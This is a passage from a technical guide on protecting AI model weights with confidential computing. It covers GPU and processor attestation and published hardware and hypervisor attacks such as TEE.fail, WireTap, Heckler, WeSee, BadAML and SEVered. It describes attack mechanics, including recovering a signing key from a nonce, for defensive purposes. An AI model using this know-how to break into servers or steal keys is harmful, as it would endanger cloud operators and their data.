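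The processor's report covers the guest and the processor's own firmware. Intel describes an arrangement in which its own service verifies the evidence for the guest and an independent NVIDIA service verifies the evidence for the GPU. Alternatively, software in the guest can check the GPU, and the firm then checks only the processor's report from outside. This works if the guest's measurement includes the checking software, because the host then can't replace that software unnoticed.

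### The procedure

The first five steps below are the checks that Gu and colleagues describe for an NVIDIA GPU. The processor's report goes through the same stages, with certificates from Intel or AMD.

1. The verifier generates a random number, called a nonce, and the GPU includes it in the report. This rules out replay, because a report that the host recorded last month contains a different number.
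2. The verifier checks the signature on the report. The host carries the messages between the GPU and the verifier, and this step stops it from editing one on the way. The GPU derives the signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, in which each vouches for the one below, from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. This rules out a chip that NVIDIA did not make. The driver supplies a root certificate, but a compromised driver could supply an attacker's, so the verifier uses its own copy.
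4. The verifier asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates. This rules out keys that NVIDIA knows to be stolen. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the request can contain a nonce too, though the sample command there omits it. Without one, a host might replay an answer from before the revocation.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, and identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists for those versions and looks for differences. This rules out altered firmware.
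6. If both reports pass, the firm's key service encrypts the weight key so that only this guest can read it. For this, the guest generates its own key pair, and the processor's report ties the public key to the guest's measurement. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a design for parties that distrust each other, uses the same link. It rules out interception, since the host can deliver the encrypted key but cannot open it.

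NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the nonce and the measurements, and the firm's policy should require both.

Genuine firmware with a known flaw also passes the comparison, because it matches the reference values for its own version. The firm therefore has to set a minimum version and raise it after each important fix. For one flaw in AMD's EPYC 7003 processors, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the corrected firmware and the lowest version a verifier should then accept, 0x1D (29 in decimal).

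A mismatch can occur without an attack. Some Hopper GPUs have had a faulty memory channel permanently switched off, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise this repair, so a sound GPU can fail the check. The firm should still withhold the key, then update the driver and repeat the check.

The guest's own measurement helps only if the firm knows the correct value and what the image contains. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the image's hash before any production key is released, and it specifies an image without remote login or a root command line. Building the image this way also settles the earlier question of who can open a command line inside the guest.

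### False identities, counterfeit cards and altered firmware

The easiest way to spoof a GPU is to give another card, or a program, the expected model's vendor and device numbers, as with the false disk described earlier. This works against software that only lists the installed hardware, but the impostor fails the signature check because it has no key that NVIDIA has certified.

A counterfeiter can also change the label and stored name of an older or cheaper card. If the card supports attestation, its certificates still describe the chip that NVIDIA made, and the certificate chain includes one for the GPU model. Without attestation, the buyer has only weaker tests, such as filling the card's memory and timing a known workload. These would expose a card with half the advertised memory but perhaps not one with modified firmware. A worn GPU sold as new will usually pass attestation, because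 the report covers identity and firmware but not condition.

Altered firmware has to get past secure boot and then the comparison of measurements. Both checks depend on the first code to run, which the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. If that code has a flaw, an attacker may be able to control what the chip measures or steal the key that signs the measurement report. A verifier cannot distinguish a report signed with a stolen key from a real one, and revoking the key helps only after somebody notices the theft.

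### A stolen signing key

AMD designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage from such a theft. Each layer of firmware has a security version *v* between 0 and 255, and the chip holds a secret root seed. At start-up the chip hashes the seed 255 − *v* times and derives the signing key from the result, so version 29 uses the value after 226 hashes and version 20 uses the value after 235. An attacker who takes over version 20 can derive the keys of older versions by hashing further, but cannot reverse nine hashes to derive the key of version 29. A firm that requires version 29 should be safe from keys stolen on machines running older firmware.

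This protection fails if an attacker gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered it from an EPYC 7413, a processor from AMD's Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. They exploited a flaw in the chip's built-in code to run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the fuses holding the seed against reading but not against writing, and that write access was enough to recover the seed. An attacker with the seed can forge a report for any firmware version.

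The attack requires control of the host and of the flash chip that stores the server's firmware, both of which a malicious provider has. It does not require physical access. AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That answer is weak, because AMD introduced version-dependent keys to stop an attacker with old, flawed firmware from impersonating a machine with new firmware, and it cannot patch code that is fixed in the chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the EPYC 7003 generation. The certificate for an AMD signing key identifies the processor's generation, so the firm can refuse EPYC 7003 processors, and it should if it doesn't trust the host.

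### A genuine report from another machine

An attacker can also relay a valid report without compromising any keys. Suppose the firm has rented the single B200 recommended earlier. The provider gives the firm's guest a B200 with confidential mode turned off, and keeps another B200 with the mode turned on in a second server. When the firm's nonce arrives, the host forwards it to the second server. The GPU there signs a report containing the nonce, and the host passes that report back.

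The nonce is fresh, the signature and certificates are valid, and the firmware matches NVIDIA's list. If the firm releases the key on this evidence alone, the guest decrypts the weights and loads them into the unprotected GPU, where the host can read them. The attestation report shows that a genuine GPU signed it, but not that this GPU is the one connected to the guest.

To defeat the relay, the firm needs an unbroken link from the GPU to the weight key. The GPU has to sign its part of the exchange that creates the session keys, using the identity that appears in its report. The guest then puts a hash of the GPU's report, the session details and its own public key into the processor's report, which has a field for data the guest chooses (64 bytes on Intel TDX). The firm encrypts the weight key to the guest's public key. The host could still relay the whole session to the second server, but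 only the guest and the second server's GPU would have the session keys, so the unprotected GPU would receive ciphertext it could not decrypt.

PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) builds this link on an Intel TDX server with an H100 GPU. The processor's signed evidence includes both the GPU's report and the set-up of its session.

A standard format would spare each firm from designing its own link. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes one for TDX guests with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A verifier would have to establish that the processor, guest and GPUs belong together before anyone released a key. The draft dates from May 2026 and was due to expire on 22 November unless renewed, so a buyer should ask whether a provider's verifier makes this check.

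The link depends on a trustworthy report from the processor. Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 showed that someone with physical access could forge one cheaply.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

On 30 September 2025, researchers disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX, Intel's older protection for individual programs. TDX still uses SGX to sign its reports. The attack used a memory-bus interposer on servers with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the hardware cost less than $1,000 and the researchers obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain service, and received the secret its encryption depends on.

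Four weeks later, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) again puts the cost below $1,000 using second-hand equipment, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors.

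The interposer observed the encrypted data passing between the processor and one memory channel. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating-system kernel, to place the targeted data on the observed module and to make the processor fetch it from memory instead of from its caches. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) describes a three-minute attack using a version of the equipment that fits in a briefcase. The attacker can remove the equipment after obtaining the key.

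The encryption did not prevent this because it is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer cannot decrypt a value directly but can see when it recurs. Chuang and colleagues attribute this choice to memory size. Intel's earlier design for client computers varied the ciphertext and detected replayed data, but it protected only 512 MB, whereas the server version had to cover a terabyte.

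The researchers watched Intel's own software produce a signature. Each signature uses the permanent private key *d* and a secret number *k* that the software uses only once. While it computed with *k*, the software read values whose ciphertexts the researchers had already catalogued, and by matching the two they reconstructed *k*. The private key then follows from a single signature:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*, modulo *n*

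Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *z* is the hash of the signed message, *n* is a public constant, and *k* was the only secret among these values.

The key the researchers recovered certifies the keys that sign reports on that machine. With it, they could sign any TDX or SGX report on any computer, even with no protection running. The machine had Intel's latest updates and the status "UpToDate", so requiring a higher minimum version would not have helped. On the AMD system, they recovered signing keys from an encryption library inside a guest but did not report extracting AMD's attestation key.

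Goodin explains that the GPU's report is not tied to a particular guest, so the researchers did not need to break NVIDIA's hardware. They borrowed a valid report from another computer and presented it with a forged TDX report. Their target was dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX guests. A programming notebook and a language-model front end both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any protection.

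The link described for the rented server would not stop this attack. Someone who can forge the processor's report can write anything into the guest's field, including their own public key. They could then open a session with a genuine GPU, control the guest's end, and read the weights before encrypting them for the GPU. The firm can defend itself only by limiting which processors it accepts.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all pointed to physical security:

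- Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps such attacks out of scope. It lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned, and the B200 server in the earlier performance tests had Xeon 6 processors. A spokesman told Goodin that fuller protection would add significantly to the total cost of ownership.
- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope and plans no mitigation.
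- NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. It promised details once the researchers had published.

### What has been fixed since

The underlying weakness remains, and Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future. They suggest that programmers mix a changing counter into sensitive data so that ciphertexts do not repeat, but this requires changing how software lays out its memory. Vendors sometimes release fixes for physical attacks they consider out of scope. For example, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different attack, on its security processor.

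Operators have mostly responded by checking where a processor is. Normal attestation does not reveal this. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, observes that a report from a large data centre looks the same as one from a garage. The strictest remedy is to accept only listed processors in known places. Every TDX guest can obtain an identifier unique to its processor, so a firm that rents the same few servers for months could register their identifiers and refuse all others, which would make a key stolen from a machine elsewhere useless.

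*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) proposes a more flexible check that adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of what a machine loads at start-up. The cloud provider certifies its own TPMs, so the signature shows that the machine belongs to that provider. An attacker might run the guest at home and relay the TPM's answers from a real cloud server. To prevent this, the guest puts a hash of the TPM's signing key in its own report, and the verifier compares the start-up measurements in that report with those from the TPM.

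This scheme was built on Intel TDX servers at Google Cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the running measurements that the comparison needs. If the cloud provider supplies a virtual TPM in software, the result also depends on the provider running it properly. According to Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, Intel has announced its own scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which addresses physical attacks.

These schemes assume that the cloud provider will not attack its own hardware. That assumption is reasonable if the firm rents through a small reseller and wants evidence that the server is in a large provider's data centre. But the schemes don't protect against an employee of that provider who can enter the server room with a probe, or against a government that can compel the provider to cooperate. Confidential computing therefore currently protects the firm much better from remote administrators than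 from people who can open the server.

### Firmware that survives a reinstallation

A server's boot firmware and the code for its baseboard management controller are stored in flash memory on the board, so malicious code there survives reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disks. This matters most to a firm that rents a whole physical server, because the previous customer may have had enough control to change the firmware.

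Accelerator servers have additional controllers of this kind. In March 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025) warned of a flaw, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, in the HGX Management Controller, which is part of NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems. The firm would need this type of server for Protected PCIe. In January 2024, NVIDIA had issued a bulletin, also rated high severity, for the management controllers of its BlueField 2 and 3 network cards.

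Shen and Qin used their control of the board's management controller to rewrite the flash chip, and the flaw in Milan's built-in code then let them run their own firmware while the server started normally. The same flaw affects Threadripper PRO 5000WX workstation processors, which don't have AMD's version-dependent keys. AMD recommends securing the flash chip, and Shen and Qin say an owner can remove an implant by writing an official image to the chip.

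Neither the processor's report nor the GPU's includes a measurement of the management controller. Confidential mode already treats the host as potentially hostile, so a guest's encryption still holds if the controller is compromised, unless the controller gives an attacker access to the signing keys, as on Milan. A firm that runs without confidential mode lacks this protection and should ask whether the provider rewrites all firmware from official images between customers, how soon it installs controller updates, and whether customers can reach the management network.

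### What attestation can establish about a model

A measurement identifies software but doesn't describe what it does. The firm can interpret the hash of its guest image because it built the image, but its customers can't learn from the hash what the software does. The firm can help them by publishing the software, as Apple does for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process requests too demanding for its devices. Apple records the measurement of every production image in a public, append-only log and lets outside researchers inspect the images. A user's device sends requests only to servers that attest to a measurement in the log. This makes it hard for Apple to run a special version on one user's data without leaving a trace, though somebody still has to examine the software for flaws.

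Customers may also want to know which model answered them, or what data went into it. *Property attestation* provides signed evidence that a particular operation produced given outputs from given inputs. In PAL*M, a framework by Chantasantitam and colleagues, someone requests an operation and supplies a challenge that serves as the nonce. Software in the confidential guest hashes the inputs, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The processor's report then ties these hashes to the challenge and to the software that ran the operation.

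The evidence for a single answer covers the prompt, the model, its tokeniser, the response and the GPU's report. The firm's customers could use it to check, without seeing the weights, that an answer came from the 70-billion-parameter model and not a cheaper substitute. Adding the evidence from a fine-tuning run would link the answer to a particular training dataset.

Training data causes a practical difficulty. It often stays on a disk that the host controls, and the training software reads it in random order, which would give an ordinary running hash a different value each time. The framework instead hashes each record *d* together with its position *i* and multiplies the results in a finite field:

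*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₘ, *m*)

Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't affect the result. But if the host swaps two records, each arrives with the wrong position and the product changes.

How much time the measurements add depends on where the data is stored. When computing statistics on a large collection of books, they added only seconds to a 339-minute run if the data fitted in protected memory. With the data on disk, the run took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74 percent longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations. Training or serving a large model takes enough computation that hashing is a small part of the total.

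This evidence can show that a model scored 80 percent on a given test, but not that the test was good or that the model is safe. It can identify a dataset by its hash, but a trusted party has to say what the dataset contains. The researchers checked their protocol with a formal verification tool, but they assumed that attackers would not use memory interposers or swap GPUs. An attacker who stole a key with TEE.fail could therefore forge this evidence too. A report describes only the moment of measurement, and catching changes made afterwards requires the methods in the later section on detecting tampering.

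The same checks can protect a model that leaves its owner's premises. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing weight keys only to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a procedure similar to the one above. The workload requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor, and the GPU if the owner requires it, provides evidence that binds the challenge to the workload's measurement and to a key for receiving the secret. The broker checks certificates, signatures, revocation and freshness, and sends the weight key only if everything matches. The owner can later withdraw access by having the broker refuse new requests, but this does not recover weights that somebody has already copied.

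OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at two cloud providers. The public demonstration establishes much less, because it runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests check the protocol's logic against made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Pogorelec adds that the broker cannot tell an authorised signature from one made with a key an attacker has extracted from the hardware. Before relying on the standard, the firm should test it on the server it intends to rent. The test should include a GPU report relayed from a different machine, which the broker ought to refuse.

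## Guarding a guest against hostile virtual devices

Attestation can show that the firm's guest started with the right software on a genuine processor. The guest still depends on the host for its disk, network card and interrupts, and a hostile host can send any response to its requests. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that the processor's ownership checks do not cover shared pages. The guest's software therefore has to check everything that arrives through those pages.

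### How a virtio device works

Virtio works with most hypervisors and operating systems, according to Tsirkin and Hajnoczi (2023), in *The VIRTIO Lessons*. Its drivers and devices communicate through queues in shared memory. In the usual layout, a queue has three parts:

- The *descriptor table* lists buffers. Each 16-byte entry holds a buffer's address, its length, some flags and the number of the next entry, if the data continues there.
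- The *available ring* lists the entries that the driver has prepared for the device.
- The *used ring* lists the entries that the device has finished with and how many bytes it wrote to each.

To receive a network packet, the driver prepares a 2,048-byte buffer, describes it in entry 5 and adds the number 5 to the available ring. It then notifies the device by writing to a register that the host monitors. When a 1,500-byte packet arrives, the host copies it into the buffer, records "entry 5, 1,500 bytes" in the used ring and sends the guest an interrupt. The driver reads the used ring and collects the packet.

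In a confidential guest, the kernel copies data between a shared area and the driver's private buffers. Memory encryption does not help if a false length or address makes the kernel copy too much data, or copy it to the wrong place, because the kernel has full access to private memory.

Most driver code was written when hostile virtual devices hardly mattered. The host of an ordinary guest can already read and change all of the guest's memory, so it gains nothing by lying about a packet's length. Once the processor blocks that access, a driver that fails to check the length gives the host a way to regain it. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) reported 26,371 exposed places in a desktop-configured Linux kernel, 90 percent of them in drivers.

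### A length that changes after the check

Checking a length is not enough if the host can change it afterwards. Suppose the driver wants to copy the packet into a private buffer of 2,048 bytes:

1. The host writes a length of 1,500 in the used ring.
2. The driver reads 1,500, compares it with 2,048 and accepts it.
3. The host changes the length to 6,000.
4. The driver reads the length again, this time to make the copy, and copies 6,000 bytes.

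The last 3,952 bytes overwrite whatever follows the buffer in private memory. If that includes the address of a function, the host may be able to hijack the kernel's control flow. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Exploiting one usually depends on lucky timing, but a hypervisor can pause the guest between steps 2 and 4.

The remedy is to copy the length into private memory once, then check and use only that copy. The programmer also has to stop the compiler from turning that one read into two. The driver should likewise copy a packet's contents before interpreting them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* recommends treating shared memory like an ordinary program's memory, because both are completely untrusted.

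This adds little run-time overhead. Checking a length takes a few extra instructions, and a confidential guest has to copy the contents out of shared memory anyway. Finding every place in the drivers that breaks the rule takes much more work.

### Testing 22 drivers

*VIA* (Hetzelt, Radev and colleagues, 2021) automated that search with fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. It compiled the Linux kernel as a library inside an ordinary program, so it needed no virtual machine. Whenever a driver read from its device, a simulated device returned altered data. The fuzzer recorded which parts of the driver ran and favoured inputs that reached new code, while a memory checker caught out-of-bounds accesses.

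The researchers also removed the pauses that drivers make for slow hardware and sent interrupts when drivers were waiting for them. VIA averaged 570 runs per second, about 2,700 times as many as Agamotto, an earlier tool that needs a virtual machine.

The researchers tested 22 drivers from a Linux 5.10 pre-release version. Nineteen were for devices that the QEMU emulator provides, and three for devices in Google's confidential virtual machines. They found 50 flaws, and 20 of the 22 drivers had at least one. They judged that 27 of the flaws could leak or corrupt the guest's memory, or help another attack do so, and that the other 23 mainly threatened availability.

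One flaw affected every virtio driver. The kernel code that copies data out of the shared area never checked the length supplied by the device, so a host could overflow a private buffer without careful timing. Separately, the driver for a VMware network card kept kernel pointers in shared memory, where the host could replace them.

Hetzelt and colleagues built three working attacks on a guest protected by SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, with the kernel's address randomisation switched off. They expected the attacks to work in theory on SEV-SNP and TDX too. By publication, developers had fixed or were fixing nine of the flaws.

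The count describes a kernel from 2020, not a current one. Still, removing unusual drivers cannot solve the whole problem, because the firm's guest needs the virtio disk driver, which had six flaws, and the virtio network driver, which had two.

### Hardware tables that contain programs

At start-up, the host also gives the guest ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware. Some contain small programs, written in a language called AML, that the guest's kernel runs. *BadAML* (Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues, 2025) used such programs to attack confidential guests running Linux and Windows. An AML program can read and write the guest's private memory because it runs with the kernel's privileges.

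Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the same weakness in a real AI service, which uses SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to summarise private messages. The guest's measurement did not include the ACPI tables. A hostile host could have used them to define a fake device with access to private memory, and the attestation report would still have passed. Before the service launched, Meta, which owns WhatsApp, added a bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures.

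On TDX, the guest's virtual firmware measures the ACPI tables, so a verifier can notice a change. Kleen and Reshetova warn in *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* that even a harmless-looking table may trigger an unknown flaw in the kernel's ACPI code. They therefore also restrict the guest to the tables it needs, out of more than 55 kinds.

Takekoshi and colleagues propose a sandbox that limits AML programs to unencrypted memory. In their tests on 18 cloud instances, legitimate AML code worked normally. According to their slides for *BadAML*, each memory access by an AML program takes 14.7 percent longer on Linux and 75.8 percent longer on Windows. These accesses are few and mostly happen at start-up, so users would hardly notice the delay. A proposed Linux patch, Privasys' *ACPI* (2026), applies the same restriction.

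### Interrupts sent at the wrong moment

An interrupt makes the processor pause a program and run a *handler*, kernel code that deals with the event. The host has to send interrupts to announce packets and timer ticks. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that the host could also use interrupts to change what a confidential guest computes.

In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) focused on interrupt 128, which old 32-bit Linux programs use to request services from the kernel. Its handler puts the result of the request in a processor register. Suppose a program has just rejected a password and put a zero in that register to signal failure. If the host sends interrupt 128 at that moment, the handler replaces the zero with another number, and the program accepts the login. The host can find the right moment by watching which memory pages the guest uses, because encryption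 does not hide this.

The researchers used this method on both SEV-SNP and TDX to get past OpenSSH, the standard remote-login program, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. The TDX demonstration was easier than a real attack because the researchers had added a loop to sudo's password check that waited for the interrupt. On SEV-SNP, sudo was unmodified and one interrupt was enough every time.

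SEV-SNP was also more exposed than TDX. It delivered every interrupt the researchers tried, and 11 others reached ordinary programs as error signals. The researchers used these signals to alter the results of statistical and text-analysis programs. TDX blocks interrupts 0 to 30, except in one special case that its trusted module controls.

*WeSee* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) attacks a mechanism that AMD added for confidential guests. Some instructions need the hypervisor's help, but the hypervisor can't read the guest's registers. The processor therefore raises exception 29, and a handler in the guest copies the necessary registers to a shared page and copies the hypervisor's answer back. A hostile host could send exception 29 itself with a false reason, making the handler copy data that the guest never meant to share.

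The researchers could read and write the kernel's memory by combining many such exceptions. On an AMD EPYC 9124, they obtained the keys of an encrypted web connection in about six seconds. They also disabled a firewall and opened a root shell. TDX prevents the equivalent attack by blocking the corresponding exception, and the researchers found no similar handler in Arm's design.

The fixes differ between the two processors:

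- **TDX:** Linux now checks whether interrupt 128 came from outside the guest. The researchers' version of this check took 14 lines of code and added 460 processor cycles to each genuine use.
- **SEV-SNP, interrupt 128:** The same check is incomplete because the host has a second way to send interrupts. Linux instead turns off support for 32-bit programs by default in these guests.
- **SEV-SNP, error signals:** Software cannot reliably tell a false signal from a real one. AMD had no fix when *Heckler* appeared.
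- **SEV-SNP, exception 29:** A Linux patch checks whether the interrupted instruction could have caused the exception. It copies the register to the shared page before making this check, so the host can still learn eight bytes.

Two optional modes on AMD's processors could provide a fuller solution. With *restricted injection*, the host can send only one kind of interrupt, which signals the guest to check a shared queue. With *alternate injection*, a small trusted module inside the guest receives the host's interrupts and passes them to the operating system. Schlüter and colleagues caution that both modes change how interrupts arrive but do not filter them, so the guest's software still has to reject the harmful ones.

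Support for these modes has come slowly. *Secure Interrupt Delivery* (Wang, December 2025) reported that a prototype of alternate injection worked, but the developers had not yet submitted several of the patches to the main Linux projects. The module may also reduce performance. *Heckler* cites earlier work in which a similar arrangement cut the throughput of databases and web servers by 57 to 85 percent. Those programs constantly exchange small messages, so a language model would probably lose less throughput.

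*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes a more recent attack that does not use interrupts. It exploits the part of AMD's processors that tracks the stack, where a program stores its return addresses. A hostile host can shift the guest's stack pointer and so redirect its execution. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2025-29943, affects Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and that AMD rated its severity at 4.6 out of 10. That score seems low for a firm that rents SEV-SNP machines to protect its workloads from the host, because the attacker needs only control of the host. Such a firm should ask its provider how it has dealt with the flaw.

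TDX is therefore the safer choice against this group of attacks. TEE.fail points the other way, but it requires physical access.

### Three ways to give a guest a GPU

With *passthrough*, the guest has the whole GPU to itself and runs the vendor's driver. Kleen and Reshetova stress that this driver must withstand hostile input from the host. In confidential mode, with encrypted staging buffers or TDISP, the guest has to trust the GPU, its firmware and the driver. Without confidential mode, it has to trust the host too.

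A vendor's *virtual GPU* lets several guests share one chip. A manager program on the host gives each guest a share of the GPU's memory and computing time. Each guest has to trust this manager to keep it isolated from the others and, unless hardware protection covers this setup, not to read its data.

The manager must also check the lengths and addresses that guests send it, because they may be false. If it fails to check one, a tenant might gain control of the host and from there reach every other guest. Only the provider can update the manager, so tenants should ask which version the provider runs and how quickly it installs security fixes.

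The third method is to *forward programming calls*. A library in the guest replaces CUDA and sends each call over the network to another machine that has a GPU. The guest no longer needs a GPU driver, which removes a large piece of privileged code. However, the guest has to trust the other machine, including its operating system and forwarding software, with the weights and prompts in plaintext. An encrypted connection protects the data only in transit. Attesting the guest doesn't verify the other machine, so the firm would have to attest that one too.

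Forwarding can also be slow. The 9-billion-parameter model in the earlier performance tests needed about 185 submissions to the GPU per pass. If every submission waited for a 20-microsecond network round trip, a 4.5-millisecond pass would take 3.7 milliseconds longer. Forwarding software can reduce this delay by sending calls in batches.

For the firm's rented B200, passthrough with confidential mode requires the least trust in other people's software. A virtual GPU makes sense for a small model that would leave most of a chip idle. Forwarding suits experiments with data that is not secret.

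### Encrypting disks and network traffic

A virtual disk can follow the virtio rules and still return false data, so the guest has to encrypt and authenticate any weights, training data or checkpoints it stores there. Linux guests often use LUKS2, a disk format whose header specifies the cipher and holds the disk key, encrypted under a passphrase.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reports that eight confidential-computing systems accepted a disk header specifying a "null cipher", which leaves data unencrypted. A host could take a header made with the guest's passphrase, change the cipher for the data and leave the encrypted key unchanged. The guest would unlock the disk as usual and write its secrets in plaintext.

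To prevent this, the guest should copy the header into private memory, then check that copy and open the disk with it. Otherwise the host could replace the header after the check, as with the length in the earlier example. Trail of Bits recommends protecting the whole header with a message authentication code, a checksum that only someone with the secret key can produce. Updating the disk software to version 2.8.1 is not enough, because that version still allows the null cipher for the data itself. Seven of the eight projects had released patches by 30 October 2025, and the eighth said nobody was using the affected code in production.

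Even with a sound header, the default cipher hides data but does not detect changes to it. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential guests, encrypts data before it enters shared memory and adds an authentication tag to each stored object. The guest can use the tag to detect altered data, but the tag alone doesn't show whether the host has put back an older, valid version. The firm can include the hash of finished weights in the guest image, so that the guest can check the weights when loading the model. Checkpoints change constantly, so the guest has to keep a record of the latest version where the host can't alter it.

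Network traffic needs an encrypted connection that ends inside the guest, such as TLS, the protocol that secures websites. The host can still see when the guest sends data and how much. For inference, disk encryption adds work mainly at start-up, when the guest loads the weights. Training reads data and writes checkpoints throughout the run, so the firm should measure the slowdown on its own disks first.

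### Building a guest with little to attack

Much of the remaining protection comes from limiting which drivers the guest can run. Intel's Linux software for TDX has a driver allowlist, which by 2022 permitted only five virtio devices on the main device bus: disk, network, console, file sharing and a socket for talking to the host. The firm would have to add the GPU to this list. The allowlist does not prove that a device is genuine.

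The allowlist blocks the function that connects a driver to a device, but a driver's initialisation function can run before that. Kleen and Reshetova counted 198 such initialisation functions in Linux 5.15, with 5,198 places that could receive hostile input. They add filters for other channels, such as input/output ports and device configuration. Building the kernel without unneeded drivers is simpler and also removes their initialisation code.

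The same approach works for programs. Leaving remote login and sudo out of an image removes the two programs that *Heckler* used to gain access. Operators can also disable support for 32-bit programs, which *Heckler* found in every Linux image it surveyed, including those that Google and Microsoft recommended for confidential guests. Since Linux 6.6, they can do this at start-up without rebuilding the kernel.

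These defenses are mostly just inconvenient. Old 32-bit programs stop working, and engineers can't log in to investigate a fault, so they have to rely on logs that the guest encrypts before sending. Each change requires a new image and a new reference measurement. Intel's design also stops the guest when the kernel detects corruption, which turns some attacks into outages.

Settings that the guest loads after measurement need as much care as its programs. Trail of Bits found that a malicious insider could make the guest in WhatsApp's service load the insider's code by supplying an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start. The guest would still have passed attestation. Meta now restricts the characters in these variables and rejects dangerous variables.

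Trail of Bits believes tests with malicious input would have caught many of the 28 problems it found in that service. The firm can run such tests before it loads any real weights, on a server where it controls the host. It should give the guest one malicious input at a time: a disk header with the null cipher, an altered ACPI table, a device not on the allowlist, and a forbidden environment variable. In each case, the guest should reject the input or the key service should withhold the weight key.

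## Preventing the remapping of main memory

Even a guest that rejects every malicious input depends on the host for its memory, because each address goes through two translations and the hypervisor controls the second. Suppose the guest's page table maps page 7 of the inference server's memory to guest frame 2, and the hypervisor's table maps guest frame 2 to frame 900 in the memory modules and guest frame 3 to frame 901. If the hypervisor swaps its two entries, the server gets the contents of frame 901 when it reads page 7.

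Encryption does not prevent the swap. The processor encrypts all of a guest's private memory with one key and mixes each block's physical location into the encryption. *SEV-Step* (2023), which presents a toolkit for studying attacks on AMD's protection, reports that early chips tied ciphertext too loosely to its location, so a host could move encrypted data and still get a useful result. Newer chips prevent that, but remapping doesn't move any data. Frame 901 still holds what the guest wrote there, so it decrypts correctly.

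*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives an example with two functions on separate pages. One returns zero if a login is valid. The other does something unrelated and always returns zero. The hypervisor can't read or rewrite either function, but if it swaps the pages, the program calls the second function instead of the first, and every login succeeds.

### SEVered, the first working case

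*Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) predicted the problem from AMD's published documents, before anyone could buy a processor with SEV. It found that anyone who controlled the hypervisor's table and could send interrupts could replay data to a guest.

Two years later, Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *SEVered*, demonstrated an attack on a real SEV server. They used the guest's own web server to leak its decrypted memory. The attacker requests a file and works out which frames hold it. The hypervisor then points the file's addresses at other frames, and the attacker requests the file again. The processor decrypts the contents of those frames, and the web server sends them. By repeating this, the researchers extracted the guest's entire memory in plaintext, even while the guest was under heavy load. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and a service that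 answers network requests, but not physical access or a second guest.

The speed of reading memory depends on the service and on how many pages each request returns, according to the follow-up *Extracting Secrets from Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2019). A file of 25 pages yields 100 KiB per request, so reading 64 GiB would take about 670,000 requests. An attacker who only wants an encryption key could stop much sooner.

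An inference server would be a good target for this attack because it answers network requests all day. SEV-ES, AMD's next version of SEV, encrypted the guest's registers but did not prevent remapping.

### Recording who owns each frame

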